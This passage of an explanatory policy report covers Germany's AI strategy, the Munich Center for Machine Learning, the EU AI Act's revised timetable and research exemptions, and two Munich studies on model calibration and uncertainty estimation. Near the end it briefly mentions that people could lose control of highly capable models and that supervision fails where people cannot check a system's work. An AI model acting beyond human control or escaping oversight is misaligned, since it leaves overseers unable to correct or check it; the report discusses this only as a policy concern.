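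Defenders of the centers see their job differently. The government describes the six centers as the nucleus of German AI research and says that together they cover the whole field. Participants at the opening event of the Hightech Agenda Deutschland in October 2025 also thought Germany should build on its strengths, which they saw in research, science-based start-ups and industrial data. According to the government's summary of the discussion, the country should not only add data and computing power but aim for "leapfrogging", or skipping a stage of development.

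Leapfrogging is possible in principle but a weak basis for a strategy. A center with a large program in the foundations of machine learning is a reasonable place to look for the necessary idea, but someone has to test a new method on a large scale before anyone knows whether it beats the existing ones, and the frontier labs can do that much faster. The MCML also publishes its work, so a US or Chinese company could read about a breakthrough from Munich as soon as a German one. Germany would benefit most if the inventors started a company there and found investors. EFI considers this step weak, and describes Germany and the EU as capable in research, average in patented inventions and comparatively poor at developing innovative products.

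The case for industrial AI is better. EFI sees a trend toward smaller, specialized models that cost less to run than large general ones. The data for such models often belongs to manufacturers, hospitals and other organizations that will not give it to a competitor, and Germany has many of them. Their reluctance to share it is also a problem, because a good model often needs data from several companies. One solution is federated learning, in which each participant trains the model on its own data and shares only what the model has learned. A machine learning center can work on this kind of problem without a giant data center. Since December 2025, companies have been able to apply for €1 billion in German funding under a European program for industrial AI, which covers both foundation models and specialized ones.

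## What do trustworthy and responsible AI mean in German and EU policy, and what does the MCML contribute?

Since 2018, the German government has wanted German AI to compete with US and Chinese labs on trustworthiness as well as size. In policy documents, "trustworthy AI" is sometimes a value, sometimes a set of legal duties and sometimes a selling point. The MCML contributes useful methods, especially for estimating how uncertain a model's predictions are. But its researchers seem to choose this work themselves, and none of the center's three research areas is devoted to the dangers of the most capable models.

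### From a promise to a law

The 2018 strategy already combined the value of responsible AI for the common good with a commercial aim, the quality mark "AI made in Germany". Strictly speaking, "responsible" describes the people and organizations that build or use AI, while "trustworthy" describes the systems, but politicians often use the two words interchangeably.

In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published voluntary ethics guidelines that define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines set seven requirements for such AI: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

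The EU turned part of this list into law with the AI Act of 2024. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, these duties address bias, unpredictable behavior, poor robustness or accuracy, attacks by outsiders and a lack of transparency. Other parts of the 2019 list, including environmental well-being, remain mostly voluntary.

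The federal government's AI roadmap, the Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (May 2026), uses the term in all three senses. On values, the government wants AI to agree with human rights, democracy and the social market economy. Legally, it wants AI "Made in Germany" to comply with the AI Act and be trustworthy, safe, transparent, human-centered and sustainable. Commercially, it wants these qualities to give German and European suppliers a clear selling point. The government presents all five qualities as values laid down in the Act, although the Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not include sustainability.

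### Which rules apply now?

In July 2026 the EU changed the timetable with the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending regulation mentioned above. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for companies that provide general-purpose models |
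| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and education (before the change: 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices (before the change: 2 August 2027) |

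The EU postponed the high-risk duties mainly because the technical standards were late. These standards are supposed to tell companies how to show that a system is, for example, accurate enough. Many countries had also been slow to set up their authorities. As a result, the part of the Act closest to the everyday meaning of "trustworthy" does not yet bind anyone. Even after the new dates, a company can keep selling a high-risk system that was already on the market, unless it significantly changes the design.

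The Omnibus loosened the rules but also added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban on non-consensual images also covers systems whose makers did not intend this use, if such images are a foreseeable result and the makers have not taken reasonable precautions.

Germany's law implementing the EU AI Act took effect on 29 July 2026. The Bundestag had adopted it on 11 June, almost a year after the EU's deadline for naming national authorities, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026). The main supervisor is the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which also regulates electricity, telecommunications and railways. Its areas include AI in critical infrastructure, education and the management of workers (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The financial regulator BaFin, the media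 authorities and the existing product-safety authorities keep their own fields, and the European Commission supervises general-purpose models. National authorities have had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

The Federal Network Agency is also supposed to help companies. It runs an advice service and is setting up a regulatory sandbox where companies, especially small ones, can develop and test AI systems under its supervision before selling them. Its president, Klaus Müller, described the agency as an "enabler". This is convenient for Munich start-ups, but the agency may later have to penalize companies it has advised.

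### What does the AI Act mean for a university center?

Most of the MCML's research is outside the scope of the Act. *Article 2*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts AI developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A broader rule also leaves researchers free to develop and test AI before anyone sells it or puts it to use, even if they have a product in mind. The EU's reason is respect for the freedom of science, according to *Recital 25*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute.

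The exemptions have limits, and three of them matter in Munich:

- **Other uses.** Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, considers the "sole purpose" exemption narrow because it covers only systems that somebody builds and uses specifically for research. If a university used a research model to grade exams, it could not rely on that exemption. Ordinary AI tools that scientists use in their work also remain subject to the Act, as the Future of Life Institute's copy of the recital makes clear.
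- **Tests in the real world.** Medical AI is the hardest case. According to the trade article *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, a hospital trial could count as real-world testing and fall under the Act, while purely technical checks may still count as development.
- **Publication.** Researchers routinely put models and demonstrations online with their papers. The legal paper *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) contains the argument that lawmakers did not take this practice into account, so that researchers could come under the Act without intending to. A separate exemption for open-source AI reduces the problem but does not cover high-risk systems.

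The Omnibus left the research exemption unchanged. Researchers and companies have asked for clearer guidance on it, especially for pre-clinical research and product development, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

The Act affects the center more through the companies that use its results. A firm that turns one of the center's methods into a high-risk product becomes a "provider" and must manage risks, check its data, document the system, make human oversight possible and show that the system is accurate and robust. The professor who published the method has these duties only if they also founded the firm.

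In the Omnibus, the EU moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main requirements and told the Commission to write corresponding ones into the machinery rules by August 2028. This affects makers of industrial robots, such as the MCML-linked company RobCo. Small companies also get simpler rules for quality management.

### From policy terms to research problems

Before programmers can implement a legal requirement such as "transparency", researchers have to turn it into a problem with a measurable answer. A machine learning center can help with this.

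Transparency leads to **explainability**, the study of why a model produced a particular result. One common method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. The program removes features, such as a patient's age or blood pressure, in many combinations and calculates how much each one contributed to the prediction on average. Two of the researchers behind probly, Maximilian Muschalik and Eyke Hüllermeier, also helped to build shapiq, a software package that extends this idea to groups of features that work together. These explanations describe how the model makes predictions, which may not match how the world works. They can show that a model has learned a false connection but cannot correct it.

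Robustness includes protection against deliberate attacks and, in part, depends on **uncertainty estimation**. If a model flags an unfamiliar case, a person can make the decision instead. Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the case itself, such as a photograph too blurry for anyone to tell what it shows, so it remains however much training data is used. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, which more training data can reduce.

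Researchers assess fairness through **bias measurement**, comparing a model's results for different groups, for example how often it wrongly rejects qualified women and qualified men. There are several reasonable measures, and they can conflict. If two groups differ in how often the predicted outcome occurs, an imperfect model generally cannot have equal error rates for both groups and also give scores that mean the same thing in both. Someone has to make the non-technical decision of which kind of equality matters more.

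Measuring bias also requires sensitive data, because nobody can check whether a model disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it. The Omnibus allows more developers and users of AI to process such data for this purpose, but only if other data, including artificial data, would not work. They must delete the sensitive data afterwards. Checking for bias remains voluntary for most of them.

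### Teaching a language model to doubt

Language models often sound equally sure of right and wrong answers. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained models to give a realistic confidence score with each answer. The team, most of whom belong to both TUM and the MCML, presented the work at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference.

The aim is "calibration". MCML's *Teaching Language Models to Express Uncertainty* (2026) gives an example: about 80 percent of the answers a model gives with 80 percent confidence should be right.

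The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by collecting rewards. The model first answers a question and then rates its confidence from 0 to 10, which the researchers convert to a probability *p*. Before scaling, the reward is log(*p*) if the answer is right and log(1 − *p*) if it is wrong. Suppose the model is right 70 percent of the time on one kind of question. If it states 70 percent, its average reward is about −0.61. If it states 90 percent, the average falls to −0.76 because each wrong answer carries a much larger penalty. If it states 50 percent, the average is −0.69. The model therefore earns the highest average reward by stating the true probability.

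The main test used a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and a set of trivia questions. Training reduced the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy from 35 percentage points to about 2. Given one right and one wrong answer, the model rated the right one higher about 86 percent of the time, up from 59 percent, where 50 percent would be chance. The share of right answers stayed at 63 percent, as intended, because the researchers rewarded only the confidence score.

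Results on new kinds of questions were mixed. The gap fell from 45 points to 11 on medical exam questions but stayed at about 29 on questions about everyday knowledge, although the model got better at separating right from wrong answers there. A rival method, in which a separate program reads the model's internal state, was slightly better calibrated on the trivia questions but did worse on both new sets.

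Under the AI Act, this method could help most with human oversight, because a doctor could check low-confidence answers first. But the trained model still got almost half of the medical questions wrong, and its confidence separated right from wrong answers only moderately well, so a doctor could not safely skip the high-confidence answers. The method also does not explain an answer or show whether the model is less reliable for some groups of patients.

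Each training run took a week on a single graphics chip, so a university can afford this kind of research. But Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They expect similar results on larger models but did not have the computing power to check.

### Comparing ways to measure uncertainty

Researchers have published many methods for estimating uncertainty, but in different software and tested on different tasks, so a company has little basis for choosing one. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) present a free software package that brings these methods together. Users can add an uncertainty method to an existing model and measure whether the resulting estimates are useful. The team comes mostly from LMU and the MCML, and NeurIPS 2026 accepted the paper for an oral presentation. According to MCML's *One Toolbox for Many Kinds of Uncertainty* (2026),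 the researchers compared around 20 methods.

The results are less flattering to the field than one might expect:

- **Refusing difficult cases.** The researchers let image classifiers decline the pictures they were least sure about. An ordinary model with no special uncertainty method did nearly as well as the best ones.
- **Recognizing unfamiliar images.** Here the special methods clearly helped. One of the best was an "ensemble", a group of models trained separately, whose disagreement is a sign of uncertainty.
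- **Choosing what to learn next.** On data in tables, no method beat a simple rule that asks for labels where the model's two top guesses are closest. Most did not even beat random choice.

Another test, of "conformal prediction", bears directly on regulation. In this method, a program gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and makes the set large enough to contain the right answer with, for example, 90 percent probability. Hofman and colleagues tested four versions on images of mouse bone that several people had labeled, so they could check each image separately. All four versions reached 90 percent on average, but only 74 to 79 percent of the individual images met that standard. A system can thus meet the standard on average while failing on many of the difficult cases, which may be the ones where a patient most needs a reliable answer.

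A company could use probly to gather evidence for the Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness. Regulators and standards bodies would still have to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable in a medical device or a hiring tool. In the comparison, no method performed best on every task, so a standard that prescribed one method for all purposes would be a mistake. The government plans to support AI standardization and connects this partly to the domain-specific AI systems that the top centers are to help develop, so such findings could inform the rules.

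### Who decides that the MCML works on this?

The MCML's funders do not appear to require work on trustworthiness. The only condition in the GWK's announcement of the permanent grant was a scientific review. In the roadmap, the government asks the future top centers to become more applied but does not ask them to do more work on trust. Unless the grant notices to the universities contain further conditions, the researchers choose their own topics, as is normal at German universities.

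The MCML also describes its work in terms of trust less often than some of its partners do. DLR Projektträger lists the center's guiding ideas as human-centered AI, automated machine learning, explainability and open science. When the permanent funding began, Thomas Seidl described the MCML's methods as "efficient, automated and explainable", according to idw. The DLR overview also shows that the Lamarr Institute works on procedures for certifying AI systems and that ScaDS.AI has made responsible AI one of its five main areas. Based on these descriptions, the MCML would not be the obvious choice if the government wanted one center to lead on trustworthy AI. However, the descriptions are several years old, and the two studies show that researchers in Munich do such work without using the label.

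The acknowledgments in the two papers make the MCML's contribution harder to judge. *Rewarding Doubt* acknowledges support from the Bavarian economics ministry and the German Research Foundation (DFG), which funds projects that scientists propose. The probly paper lists the DFG, a private foundation, a Czech funder and a federal program of AI graduate schools. Neither paper lists the MCML's basic grant, although it may have paid some of the salaries. The Munich graduate school in the federal program, run by LMU and TUM, specializes in reliable AI, so the government did fund work on trust in Munich, but through a different program from the MCML's grant.

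The MCML's focus matches EU policy least closely on the most capable models. Some researchers worry that people could lose control of such systems, or that criminals could use them for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce these dangers. Individual MCML members may study them, but the center's guiding ideas do not include them.

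Work on uncertainty helps only a little with loss of control. A powerful model that reported its uncertainty accurately would be easier to supervise, but *Rewarding Doubt* depends on questions whose answers the trainers can check, and loss of control is most worrying where people can no longer check what a system does. Researchers also need access to the strongest models to study them properly, and these belong to companies outside Germany. Misuse is easier for universities to study. The new EU ban on sexual deepfakes, for instance, creates a need for safeguards that users cannot easily get around, and a university can test these on openly available image generators.

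### Is "trustworthy" mainly a brand?

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the EU's expert group, wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* when the group's guidelines appeared in 2019 that trustworthy AI was a marketing story invented by industry. He also objected that the group had dropped the "red lines" he had helped to draft, which would have ruled out uses such as autonomous weapons. He still considered the guidelines the best in the world at the time.

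Critics can also point to the 2026 roadmap. The government has numerical targets for start-ups and for companies that use AI, but none for trustworthiness. Trustworthiness is only one of several qualities by which the three planned domain-specific systems may stand out, so a system that stood out only for its efficiency would qualify. The measures suggested for the planned frontier model do not include trustworthiness either.

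Defenders of the term can argue that it directs research toward real problems and helps products reach the market. The claim about research is partly right, since the Munich graduate school for reliable AI shows that the idea can attract public funding. But researchers everywhere study uncertainty and explainability because unreliable models cause problems regardless of policy, and the MCML would probably do much of this work anyway.

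The claim about market entry is harder to support. The government hopes test centers and sandboxes will make research-based products easier to sell by showing that companies can comply with the AI Act in practice. That is plausible, especially for small firms without a legal department. But the Act applies to every company that sells in the EU, including US and Chinese ones, so compliance alone cannot distinguish German products from their competitors. German firms would gain an advantage only if they could comply sooner or more cheaply, or if customers elsewhere paid extra for compliant products. The first real test will come after 2 December 2027, when companies have to show that new high-risk systems meet the requirements. It will then be possible to see whether they use methods from Munich to do so.
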